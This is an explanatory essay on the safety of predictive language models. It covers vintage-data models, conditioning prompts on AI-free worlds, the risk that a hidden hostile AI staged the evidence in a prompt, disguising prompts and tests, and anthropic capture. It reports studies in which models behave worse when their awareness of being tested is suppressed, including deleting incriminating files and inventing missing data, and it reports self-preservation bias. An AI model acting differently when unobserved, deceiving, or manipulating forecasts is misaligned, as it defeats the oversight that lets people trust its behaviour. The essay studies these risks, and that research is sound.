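Turning a vintage base model into an assistant requires example conversations, and ordinary ones are full of modern facts and modern ideas about how a chatbot should behave. For talkie, Levine and colleagues took the first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other books with a regular structure. They then trained talkie using Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgments of its answers, which raised talkie's average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

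They acknowledge that a modern judge inevitably makes the model less true to its period. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in numbered lists like those in a web article. Style matters for self-location because the base models tested so far began to treat their own writing differently only after post-training taught them an assistant's voice. A vintage model trained on Claude's judgments could learn some of that voice. *Chronologic* reports that none of the models it tested was entirely free of a style common to language models.

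Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule, requiring every word in an example answer to come from a passage written before 1913 or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected answers that broke the rule. One version of TypewriterLM, trained on about 288,000 such answers, followed instructions roughly as well as talkie on most of their measures. Yan and colleagues applied a similar rule to DatedGPT. When they retrained another date-limited model on their examples, its average benchmark score rose from 40.3 to 44.0, so strict examples need not weaken a model.

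Other teams use a modern model to filter existing examples. He et al. kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 classified, with full confidence, as ones that could have taken place before 2000. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes using a smaller OpenAI model to remove statements that could become outdated.

These methods control the words and facts in the examples, but the form of the exchange can also suggest that an AI is answering. A stranger asks about any subject and immediately gets an answer from a writer with no name, age or profession. Luo and colleagues took some of their longer examples from catechisms and parliamentary debates, which at least show people answering questions. A developer who needs only a predictor can avoid the problem by using the base model.

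### What a model can infer from its own existence

Talkie does not seem able to identify the period its text comes from. Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes David Duvenaud as writing that such models are "not smart enough yet (as far as we can tell)" to work out their cutoff date by introspection. This was an informal remark rather than a measurement. The verb-tense experiments on modern base models suggest that a model can encode its date fairly precisely without being able to state it.

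Hubinger and colleagues point out that a more capable model could infer its era from its size, its architecture, and the amount and kind of text it has read. Talkie's 260 billion tokens would fill roughly two million books of ordinary length. No machine in 1930 could read that much, so a model that understood how much it had read could conclude that it was running much later.

Scanning errors are another clue. Levine and colleagues reproduce a passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which stray carets and brackets break up the words in ways no typesetter would. A model can predict such text well only if it learns what kinds of mistakes the transcription software makes. It has then learned about a modern machine, even if every sentence in its training data dates from before 1931. Careful human transcription would remove this clue but would be very expensive.

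Prompts can also reveal the date. A capable vintage model with a 1930 cutoff might infer from a few examples of Python code that machines now follow written instructions. Small models seem to miss this kind of evidence. When asked about Claude Code, a product from 2025, the 2024 version of DatedGPT invented an answer instead of recognising that the question came from after its cutoff.

Training only on old text loses its main benefit once a model infers that it is a machine that predicts text. The model may have started with a one-in-a-billion estimate that powerful AI exists, but it is itself an AI, which is good reason to expect others. Hubinger and colleagues add that such a model might treat its own existence as fixed and make every history it predicts lead to its creation. Asked to predict fifty years of physics after 1930, it might predict that physicists build a predictor, and then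 predict what that predictor would write.

One possible safeguard is to ask only about the period between the end of the training text and the building of the model, when the model did not yet exist. But the model may not know how long that period was, and in a history it imagines, somebody might build it sooner. For talkie, the period starts in 1930 and includes the invention of the computer and most of the history of AI. A good predictor that continued history from 1930 for several decades might include the invention of thinking machines in its predictions, even if it knew nothing about itself.

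### Why the model must know that it is not in the past

Hubinger and colleagues also recommend predicting the past to protect against self-fulfilling predictions. A forecast made today cannot change whether a bank failed in 1931, so a model gains nothing by choosing a forecast for its effect on the bank. They note, however, that the model has to place itself after the events it predicts, because otherwise it may treat its forecast as still able to affect them.

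Suppose a developer asks a vintage model how likely a bank is to fail in the spring of 1931, and the bank reacts to published forecasts like the one in the earlier example. If the model's answer is based on the assumption that it is running in 2026, when none of the bank's customers will read it, the best forecast is 5%, the chance of failure without a published forecast. If the model instead assumes that it is writing for a newspaper in January 1931, it faces the same choice as a present-day forecaster. Either 5.9% or 94.1% would be accurate if printed, and the model may give the higher one.

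That answer would be wrong, but it could not harm a bank that closed or survived generations ago. Hubinger and colleagues think this kind of failure might be acceptable, since the prediction would fulfil itself only in a world that is not ours. They worry more about predictions that would fulfil themselves in many worlds. For example, an essay that persuades its readers to build a certain machine could be as persuasive to the developer in 2026 as to a reader in 1931.

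The condition conflicts with the reason for using old text. A developer could meet it by telling the model that it is a computer program running in 2026 and that the events in question are long over. But the model would then know that people have built machines that predict text, and the old text was chosen to prevent that.

A vintage model that does not represent itself does not need to meet the condition, because it cannot choose an answer for its effects without accounting for someone reading it. Talkie may be such a model. The danger comes when a more capable model infers that people read its forecasts but still treats the year its training text ends as the present.

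Giving such a model the current date may not be enough to correct it. In the verb-tense experiments, a different date in the prompt usually changed the year a model stated but not its older sense of time. A vintage model told that it is running in 2026 might repeat the date and still predict as if it were 1930.

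## Asking a current model to predict a world without AI

A developer who wants to keep modern training data can change the prompt instead. The model keeps what it has learned about AI, but the prompt gives it evidence of a world in which nobody has built a powerful AI system. The prompt might just carry an earlier date. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest describing events that would hold AI back, such as a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a steep rise in the price of computing, or an AI winter (a period when interest and funding fall sharply). Their most extreme example is a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to work for a long time without anybody building an AI. The event doesn't have to be desirable, but it has to slow AI down a lot and be reasonably likely by the model's own estimate.

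### From the prompt to the continuation

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a forum post by James Lucassen, describes how to write such a prompt. Developers make up press statements, news articles and research papers from the world they want, and end the prompt with the title of a paper that reviews the next ten years of alignment research. The model then writes the paper.

Suppose a prompt contains several newspaper reports from 2027 about an earthquake that destroyed most of the world's advanced chip factories, followed by the heading of a bank analyst's report from 2031. The predictor first has to work out how this text could have got into its data. There may have been an earthquake, but the reports could also come from a novel or a hoax. It then has to infer what else would be true in each case. After a real earthquake, computing would be scarce, AI companies would probably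 have stopped training larger models, and banks might rely on people for their forecasts again. The predictor also has to work out how the world would have changed by 2031 before it can predict what the analyst would write, although the prompt contains nothing about the years in between.

A model can fail to predict the future for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Its training data contains no documents from the future, so it may treat a report dated 2031 as something a person wrote today. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, and it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. Its answers were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of success in the US midterm elections even when the article was dated to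 a year without midterms. They concluded, with little confidence, that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. One remedy they propose is training a model on text in date order, so that it always has to predict later text from earlier text.

### How unlikely the imagined world can be

A hostile AI that already exists in secret could also have staged the evidence in the prompt. Lucassen imagines an AI that has taken over its own world and fakes a thousand years of alignment research there, hoping that people elsewhere will use a predictive model to simulate that world and copy the results. This AI exists only in the simulated world, but real people would read the text that the model generates as the AI's work.

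Let e be the probability the model gives to such an AI before it reads the prompt, and let c be the probability that the evidence in the prompt would arise in the ordinary way if there were no such AI. Assume that the AI, if it exists, is certain to stage exactly this evidence. The staged explanation then has a weight of e × 1, and the ordinary one has a weight of (1 − e) × c. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an AI staged the evidence is the first weight divided by the sum of the two:

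P(staged) = e / (e + c(1 − e)).

The table shows the result when the model puts the probability of a hidden hostile AI at 0.1%.

| Ordinary probability of the evidence (c) | Probability that an AI staged it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |
| 0.001% | 99% |

Even if the prompt described something certain to happen (c = 100%), the probability of staging would still be 0.1%. Hubinger and colleagues call this a floor, and training on old text is meant to lower it. Staging becomes the more likely explanation once c drops below about e. A developer who keeps modern text in the training data has to accept whatever value of e the model has learned. Hubinger and colleagues expect that e could be quite high by the time such powerful predictors exist, if only because the model can't be sure what other AI laboratories are doing.

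The value of c is the chance that everything in the prompt would arise in the ordinary way, including the event meant to make the prompt safer. Suppose that a piece of research has a 1% chance of appearing in the ordinary way, and that a prompt presenting it has a 9% chance of leading the model to predict a hostile AI. If the developer adds an unrelated earthquake that also has a 1% chance, c drops to 0.01% and the risk rises to 91%. The earthquake is worth adding only if it removes a larger risk, which is that people in the imagined world build a hostile AI before anyone does the research.

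The calculation uses the model's estimates, not the developer's. A developer might put the chance of nuclear war at 1%, while a model that is better at predicting international politics estimates 0.001%. The developer would then expect a 9% risk when the actual risk is 99%. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having the model estimate the probability of a future event beforehand, but they expect this to be much harder for events in an alternative version of the present.

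How much of this risk a developer should accept depends on its best alternative plan. Lucassen multiplies the odds that a hidden AI exists by the odds that the alternative succeeds, and advises never using a condition less likely than the result. If the chance of a hidden AI, e, is 0.1% and the alternative has an even chance of success, the limit is about 0.1%. At that limit, the imagined world is as likely to be staged as the alternative is to fail. If the alternative has only a one in ten chance of success, the limit drops to about 0.01%. Lucassen warns that even approaching the limit would require extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

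### Shorter periods and separate prompts

A hostile AI may exist in the imagined world from the start, or people may build one during the period the model has to imagine. Asking only about the near future reduces the second risk but increases the first, because good research is less likely to appear in a short time.

Suppose, for illustration, that a research result has a 10% chance of appearing within ten years but only a 0.1% chance of appearing within one, and that the chance of somebody building a hostile AI is 20% within ten years and 1% within one. If e is 0.1%, a prompt for the result in ten years' time has a 1% risk of staging and a 20% risk from a new AI. Prompting for the same result next year lowers the risk from a new AI to 1% but raises the risk of staging to 50%.

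Developers can also split the research into separate short runs, as they can to keep a human author plausible. Suppose a project has two independent parts, each with a 1% chance of appearing in the ordinary way. The chance of both appearing is 0.01%, and a single prompt for both has a 91% risk of getting its answer from a hostile AI. With two separate prompts, the risk is 9% for each and about 17% that at least one answer comes from a hostile AI. Splitting doesn't help when each step of the research depends on the last, because developers can't safely feed one answer into the next prompt.

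The 17% figure is also correct only if the two risks are independent, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that they may not be. If the model's predictions already settle whether hostile AIs are likely, and only its users are unsure, every run turns out the same way and further runs add no risk. Lucassen adds that a hostile AI that hid its traces from the internet would keep the model's predictions uncertain, which would make the risks more independent. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest comparing the answers from many similar runs and using the one that most runs agree on. This helps only if a single bad answer does no harm before it is compared with the others, and it might do harm if the predicted AI tries to hack the computer it runs on.

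### Objections to the calculation

Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, questioned in the comments on Lucassen's post whether a hostile AI could be sure of staging the right evidence, since it would have to guess which prompt the developers would write. If it guesses correctly one time in ten, its weight in the formula drops from e to e/10, and when c is 0.1%, the risk of staging falls from 50% to 9%. Developers could make guessing harder by picking at random from many suitable events.

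Lucassen replied that random choice is no safer than a vaguer prompt. Suppose there are ten suitable disasters, each with a 0.1% chance, and no two can happen together. If the developers pick one at random, an AI can only guess which one, and the risk is 9%. If the prompt reports only that one of the ten has happened, c is 1%, so the risk is also 9%. Jermyn concluded that developers should use the least specific condition that works. Lucassen agreed but wanted a proof before giving up on random choice, in case it helps in more complicated situations.

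Fiction also affects the calculation. Suppose a real event would produce the reports in the prompt with probability 0.001%, but novelists and hoaxers would produce them with probability 1%. The ordinary probability c is then just over 1%, so the risk of staging is about 9% instead of 99%. The developer gains little from this lower risk, because the model will almost certainly continue a story about an earthquake instead of describing what would follow a real one.

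A model might also revise its assumptions about the world until the evidence no longer seems strange. If it is shown unusually good alignment research, it might infer that the whole field is more advanced. Hubinger and colleagues think this could limit how improbable the evidence seems, and therefore how odd the predictions become.

The most basic objection is that a language model may have no stable estimate of e. Lucassen lists as an open question whether anyone can safely test what probability a model assigns to a manipulative AI. Without that measurement, the formula still shows how the risk grows as prompts become less likely, but the percentages in the table are only illustrations.

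Since no prompt can completely rule out a hostile AI, Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding that experts in the imagined world agree on a fairly safe way to build AI, in case the model still predicts that one is built. This added detail lowers c further, and it works only if the developers know of a method that the model also treats as safe.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

An earlier date creates a different problem, because the model's training data covers what happened afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model with training data up to 2022 that is prompted with text about a nuclear war in 2020. The data shows that no such war happened, so the model may treat the text as fiction or as evidence that a superintelligent AI manipulated the past. Even a prompt with a true date and no invented event works only if the model can make predictions without using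 what it learned about later years.

Researchers who test AI forecasters have measured this ability because they want to use past questions whose answers are already known. Their experiments are most relevant to using an earlier date. They are less relevant to an earthquake in 2027, which contradicts nothing the model has learned, and they do not involve imagining a world without AI.

In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave Llama 2 70B the openings of 1,000 earnings calls (companies' discussions of their results with investors) held between September and November 2019. They told the model the date of each call, instructed it to consider only information available by then, and asked it to predict the company's risks in 2020. The name "COVID-19", which did not yet exist, appeared in 6.8% of the answers, compared with 12.2% without the instruction. Knowledge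 of the pandemic also affected the answers less directly. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the predictions for 2020, compared with 2.2% when the researchers repeated the test with calls from 2018 and asked about 2019.

In another test, they gave the base version of the model the biographies of two candidates for the US House of Representatives and told it to use only information from before election day. It picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time, even in races so close that researchers usually treat the result as unpredictable.

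Later knowledge clearly leaked into these answers, but the model may not have located itself. It could mention COVID-19 simply because text about business risks in 2020 usually does, without inferring that it was a language model, that it was running years later or that anybody was testing it. The leak might even be a good prediction for a pure predictor, because people tell a reader to ignore later events only when those events have already happened, so the instruction is evidence that the document dates from after 2019. A prompt containing only text that could have existed in 2019 might reduce the leakage.

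### Simulated and true ignorance

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the instruction by telling nine models to answer resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus using only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. The answers to 201 of the questions became known before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model had probably read them. The answers to another 276 became known after the latest cutoff, so no model could have read them. The models therefore had to simulate ignorance on the first set but were actually ignorant on the second. If the instruction worked, they should do about equally well on both.

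The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in scores between the older and newer questions. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. They suggest that heavily reported events such as elections are harder for a model to suppress.

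Asking the models to reason step by step changed little. Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. They forecast well on the newer questions but had a larger gap than the other models. The gap was 0.086 compared with 0.064 when the models answered directly, and 0.097 compared with 0.067 when they were asked to reason. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the date limit, so a developer who read it would usually have found nothing wrong.

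Human forecasters on Metaculus found the two sets of questions almost equally difficult, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. But the newer questions might still have been harder for the model. People forecast each question when it opened, using up-to-date news, whereas a model that followed the instruction would have to forecast from January 2023, looking further ahead for the newer questions than for the older ones. Some of the gap could therefore remain even if the model followed the instruction perfectly.

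Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. For questions resolved in the last quarter of 2024, Li and colleagues report a score of 0.136 (lower is better) for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, and 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, scoring 0.23 to its 0.21. This is good evidence of a leak, although it rests on only two models.

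### What a date in the prompt changes

Financial data show more clearly the difference between the knowledge a model reports and the knowledge it uses. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as share prices and inflation figures. The models chose among several values and reported whether they already knew the answer or were predicting it. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, leaving out those a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

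With no date in the prompt, GPT-5 reported already knowing the answer 39% of the time and was right 76% of the time. When the prompt set the date to the end of the month before the event, it reported knowing the answer 1% of the time but was still right 75% of the time. For example, when the prompt set the date to December 31, 2020, GPT-5 reported not knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly picked $55.51. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B also stopped reporting that they knew the answers, without becoming less accurate. DeepSeek-V3.2 reported knowing more when given a past date, and its accuracy also barely changed.

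A model told that AI does not exist might stop mentioning AI while still using what it knows about AI to make predictions. This would resemble the result of the verb-tense experiments.

Checking each claim in a model's reasoning can remove some of the leaks. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split models' explanations of their forecasts into single claims and estimated how much each one influenced the forecast. When the prompt only stated a date limit, claims based on later information accounted for 1.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 5.2% (Qwen3.5-35B) of the influence. Having the models review their own claims reduced this to 0.8% to 1.7%. But the method covers only the written reasoning, and Li and colleagues found that forecasts can benefit from later knowledge that never appears there.

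*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) shows that suppressing a fact is easier than suppressing its consequences. Three models told to act as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date succeeded on about 82.5% of questions that asked directly about a later event, but on only 19.2% of questions about something the event had affected. For example, a model whose knowledge ended in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics to take place in 2020, because it could not know that a pandemic would delay them until 2021. Two reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions, at roughly 50% and 70%. This seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues because the tests reward different things. In this test, a model can succeed by working out which answer fits the earlier date, even if it remembers the real one, whereas a forecasting question has no such alternative answer.

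To predict a world where AI development stopped in 2018, a current model would have to leave out both ChatGPT and its effects on chip makers' share prices, electricity demand and the way bank analysts write their reports. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved results on questions about consequences by having models first restate the date limit and recall relevant facts from before it. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on their stricter measure from 50.5% to 66.4%, while telling it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%. The best prompts still failed on 29% to 41% of these questions across the three models they tested.

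## Hiding dates and signs of deployment

An ordinary request to a deployed model reveals a lot about the model's situation. A newspaper that wants a forecast might write a prompt that names the model, gives today's date, lists the available tools and asks how likely a bank is to fail. A developer can remove these cues without inventing a world that has no AI, by making the prompt look like an undated report by a bank analyst that stops just before the analyst gives a figure.

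Hubinger and colleagues discuss this kind of disguise because a predictor that recognises a prompt may predict the wrong thing. When a text describes unlikely events, the model may assign a higher probability to somebody having written it to get a prediction than to the events having happened. The model can learn that people write such prompts because its training data probably contain many of them. It may then continue the prompt as the developer would have, giving the newspaper another line of instructions instead of a forecast. Fine-tuning doesn't avoid this, because users still have to ask the fine-tuned model a question.

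### Ways to disguise a prompt

A developer can screen prompts with a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell prompts from genuine documents. The developer then gives the predictor only the prompts that the discriminator classifies as genuine. The discriminator has to be at least as good at this as the predictor, or the predictor will recognise some of the prompts that pass.

Source and date labels can also help a model tell factual reports from fiction. A report labelled with a financial newspaper's web address and today's date is harder to mistake for a short story, but the label reveals the date, which the developer may have wanted to hide.

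Invented evidence can also contain mistakes. If a made-up video breaks the laws of physics in small ways, the predictor may treat it as an animated film. An AI could generate more consistent evidence, but the predictor might detect that an AI made it and start predicting that AI's output. Hubinger and colleagues suggest giving the predictor only another model's classification of an observation, for example that a picture contains a dog, so that nobody has to produce the picture.

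### Why checking is easier than faking

The main argument against disguise is that some things are much easier to check than to produce. Finding that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes some trial and error, but checking it takes only one multiplication. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published its factors, but a computer could check a proposed pair almost instantly.

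Suppose a developer writes a prompt as a future journal article announcing that mathematicians have factored RSA-2048. A real article would probably print the factors. The developer doesn't know them, and the model can detect invented ones by multiplying them together. Checking the last few digits of the product would expose most fakes. The developer can leave the factors out and let the model treat them as unknown, but a document that lacks exactly the details that are hard to fake is also suspicious.

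A fake report on a bank has to agree with the bank's accounts, past share prices and the named analyst's style, and a single mistake can reveal that it is fake. Developers can avoid many such mistakes by using genuine documents wherever possible, but none exist from the unusual worlds that careful conditioning often needs.

The same argument applies when a model reads its own output. If it were better at writing realistic text than at recognising unrealistic text, it would find nothing wrong with its own writing. Hubinger and colleagues expect recognition to be easier in general, but accept that the opposite may hold for some kinds of problem. A model that can detect fakes may not use that ability, and the base models tested so far have not treated their own text differently from other models' text. The argument is therefore stronger against relying on disguise for very capable models than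 against using it today.

### How weak cues add up

A model can recognise a prompt from several weak cues, even if none is decisive. Suppose it starts with even odds that a text is a prompt, then detects five independent cues, each twice as common in prompts as in ordinary documents. The odds double with each cue, reaching 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%. If the developer removes two of the cues, the odds are still 8 to 1, or 89%.

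The benefit depends on how suspicious the model was to begin with. The table compares even odds with a starting probability of 1%.

| Cues left | Probability of a prompt, starting from 50% | Probability of a prompt, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 24% |
| 3 | 89% | 7% |
| 1 | 67% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 1% |

A base model trained mostly on ordinary documents might start near 1%, so removing a few cues could help. An assistant will probably start much higher because it has learned in post-training to expect requests.

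Real cues are rarely independent. If a model's name and a list of its tools always appear together, they count as one cue, and removing only one changes nothing.

Removing a cue can also create a new one. Suppose the developer removes the model's name and today's date, leaving three cues. The missing name isn't suspicious, because few ordinary documents name the model that is reading them. But if every disguised prompt lacks a date and only one in ten ordinary news reports does, the missing date multiplies the odds by ten. The odds rise from 8:1 to 80:1, a probability of about 99%, which is higher than before the developer removed anything.

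### A model that knows and still predicts

Hubinger and colleagues thought that attempts to keep a model from detecting that someone is prompting it were unlikely to succeed. They preferred a model that detects the prompt but still predicts what would follow if the text had appeared in the real world. Such a model may infer that a newspaper wrote the opening of the analyst's report, but it still estimates what an analyst would write next. If the text includes the model's own earlier output, the model predicts what would follow if someone had found that text on the internet. It then matters much less whether the model assigns a probability of 89% or 97% to the text being a prompt.

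They considered this behaviour quite plausible but were unsure whether training would produce it. Even a model that behaves this way could go wrong if its training data include collections of prompts, because the newspaper's text may be most likely to appear in one of them. Developers would have to remove the collections or add evidence that the text comes from somewhere else.

Developers have a commercial reason to solve this problem, since a model that only extends its users' prompts has little use. Hubinger and colleagues see no such incentive for developers to stop a model from predicting other AIs or from accounting for the effects of its own predictions. A predictor with information that the newspaper is asking for a forecast still has what it needs to choose between 5.9% and 94.1%.

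### Making tests look like real use

Most recent work on disguise comes from researchers who test AI assistants and agents. They try to make tests and real use look alike so that a model behaves the same way in both. A predictor's developer has the harder task of making real use look like an ordinary document, but the methods are similar, and the researchers' tests show how well they work.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several ways to make tests resemble real use. In Petri, an automated testing tool, one model simulates the users and environment of the model being tested. Petri 2.0 scores each of the simulating model's actions for realism and requests a revision when the score is too low. LURE replays records of real work by AI agents and adds a test prompt at the end. Researchers can also take the opening of a real conversation,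 remove personal details and have a new model write the next reply. With this last method, models show signs of suspecting a test about as often as they do in real use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) collected records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to compare with its tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that these records help show whether the task or its surroundings reveal that a session is a test. In a summary that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the institute reported that models struggled to tell its simulated coding sessions from real ones when the tasks were harmless. For tests that invited sabotage, it reported only that its sessions were more realistic than those produced by the basic version of Petri.

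*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) measures whether extending a real session makes it less convincing. A judge compares each test transcript with a real one and chooses the more realistic. The researchers record how often it chooses the test, then compare this rate with the rate for the real session that the test continues. Ten of the 30 real transcripts used for comparison also contain misbehaviour, so the judge can't identify a test by misbehaviour alone.

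Dangerous situations are harder to disguise because they are rare in real records. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2026 that it is very hard to get models to do anything worrying without some drama or other unnatural element in the scenario. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* reports that more realistic settings and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage by Gemini agents to nearly zero. The agents may behave well in realistic conditions, or tests with fewer nudges may give them less reason to misbehave. Developers of predictive models face the same difficulty, because the prompts that most need disguising describe unusual events.

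### Suppressing the signal of being tested

Researchers can also leave the prompt alone and change how the model processes it. They record the model's internal activity on prompts that describe a test and on similar prompts that do not, then subtract one from the other to get a direction associated with being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes applying this technique, called activation steering, to six open models. At a chosen layer, the researchers change the activity *a* to

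a + αc,

where *c* is the direction, scaled to the typical size of the model's activity, and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the signal. Too strong a change makes the model incoherent.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, it mentioned being in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions that Anthropic tried made such remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, while suppressing ten random directions led to none. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

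In one of these scenarios, the model learned that it could delete incriminating files without leaving a record. It normally refused, without mentioning a test, but it deleted the files when Anthropic suppressed one of the directions. This suggests that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it, although the steering may also have impaired its reasoning. Anthropic notes that the model may not have been scheming, since recognising a test might remind it of its ethical principles.

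Suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in tests about financial crime. A version of the model from before the end of training was more sensitive to suppression. Anthropic concluded that some of the improvement during training probably came from recognising tests, but that the model had also become better behaved in other ways.

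Anthropic left scenarios that resembled its tests out of Claude Opus 4.5's training data to try to make the model less aware of being tested. An early version mentioned being tested in 12.7% of AISI's scenarios when it answered without reasoning, compared with 26.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when asked directly, it was 2–3% more accurate at telling tests from real use. By the end of training, it mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic suspects that it encouraged these remarks by training the model to think about the motives behind users' requests.

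Suppressing the signal in Opus 4.5 increased misbehaviour only slightly, and in only some of the tests. Steering along random directions had similar but weaker effects in the automated audits, so part of the increase was probably a general effect of steering. In Claude Opus 4.6, suppression made the model modestly more likely to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might be more likely to help with misuse in real use than its tests suggest, or its ability to recognise misuse, both in tests and in real use, might depend partly on judging whether it is being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

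Experiments on other models also give mixed results. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B barely changed its self-preservation bias score, while strengthening awareness reduced it from 56.7% to 39.9%. Before steering, only 0.8% of the model's answers contained words suggesting awareness, so there may have been little to suppress.

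It is also uncertain what these directions represent. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering a small OpenAI model along directions associated with flattery raised its awareness of being tested about as much as steering along directions associated with scheming. Suppressing this awareness may therefore also change how sycophantic the model is.

One of the directions Anthropic used came from comparing a sentence about an AI being tested with a sentence about an AI talking to a user. Suppressing this direction shifts the model towards representing itself as an AI in real use. This helps testers, but in a predictor it could make a self-fulfilling forecast more likely, because the predictor would assign a higher probability to people reading its answer. A predictor's developer would need a direction that separates requests to a model from ordinary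 documents, and none of these experiments looked for one.

### When a model misreads its situation

Removing dates and signs of deployment does not stop a model from inferring where a text comes from. The model might classify the text as fiction, a puzzle, a test or a simulation, and its answer will depend on that classification.

In three sets of Google DeepMind tests, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when its reasoning clearly treated a scenario as artificial as it did overall. In one scenario, an AI has to complete a clinic's patient records before an audit, finds that some data are missing, and can either report this or invent the data. Gemini behaved better when its reasoning treated a scenario as a possible trap or safety test, but worse when it treated the scenario as a puzzle or a simulation in which it was playing a part. These correlations do not show that Gemini's interpretation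 caused its behaviour, but they make it risky to assume that a model will become more careful when it notices something artificial.

Suspicion can also be useful for an agent, which can refuse to act. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, Anthropic argues that if a real situation seems outlandish to a model, it is safer for the model to question it than to play along with something harmful. But a predictor that mistakes a real bank report for an exercise will still give a number, and it may be predicting how the exercise ends instead of what will happen in reality.

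Gemini 3 showed misplaced suspicion in a public example from November 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tested it the day before its release. Storyboard18 reports that it insisted the year was still 2024. When he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, it called them fabrications and claimed to see signs of AI manipulation. Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accepted the date and apologised once it could go online.

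Models with access to search sometimes still treated the current date as the future. In February 2026 a user asked Gemini 3 an ordinary question about the US vice president. The model's reasoning described the search results as almost certainly simulated and suggested that somebody was testing how it handled future events. It usually still reached a sensible answer to questions like this. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another user describes a Gemini coding agent that invented web links and then explained that it thought 2026 was in the future.

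Gemini 3 probably failed to account for the time between the end of its training data and its use, so it treated a trick or a test as more likely than a year of news missing from that data. This happened even with accurate dates, so a developer who hides or changes dates could cause the same kind of mistake.

Gemini 3 was wrong about being in a test, so these episodes do not prove that it can recognise one. They also do not prove that its suspicions made it behave dangerously. Nobody measured how often such episodes happened, and they may tell us little about base models, because post-training can teach a model to look for tricks. The episodes do not show that confusion about the date prevents self-location either, because Gemini 3 had the year wrong but still reasoned as an AI that somebody might be testing.

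### Anthropic capture

A predictor that cannot tell where its data come from is vulnerable to anthropic capture, the belief that the data come from a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a hostile future AI could run many simulations of a present-day predictor to influence its predictions.

The size of the danger depends partly on how the predictor counts its possible copies. Suppose it assigns a 1% chance to somebody running 1,000 simulated copies of it, all with the same data as the real one. If it weights each copy by the chance that the copy exists, the expected number of simulated copies is ten for each real one, so its probability of being simulated is 10/11, or about 91%. If it instead fixes the chance of the simulations happening at 1%, and only then splits that chance among the copies, its probability of being simulated stays at about 1%. Philosophers disagree about which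 method is right, and nobody knows which one a trained predictor would use.

Suppose the predictor counts copies and also expects the operators to make the simulated bank fail every time. It then forecasts a 91% chance of failure, although the real chance is 5% if nobody reads the forecast. If the newspaper prints the forecast, frightened customers raise the real chance to about 93%. The hostile AI would have caused a run on a real bank without any contact with it. The same thing would happen if the AI didn't exist, as long as the predictor expected it to.

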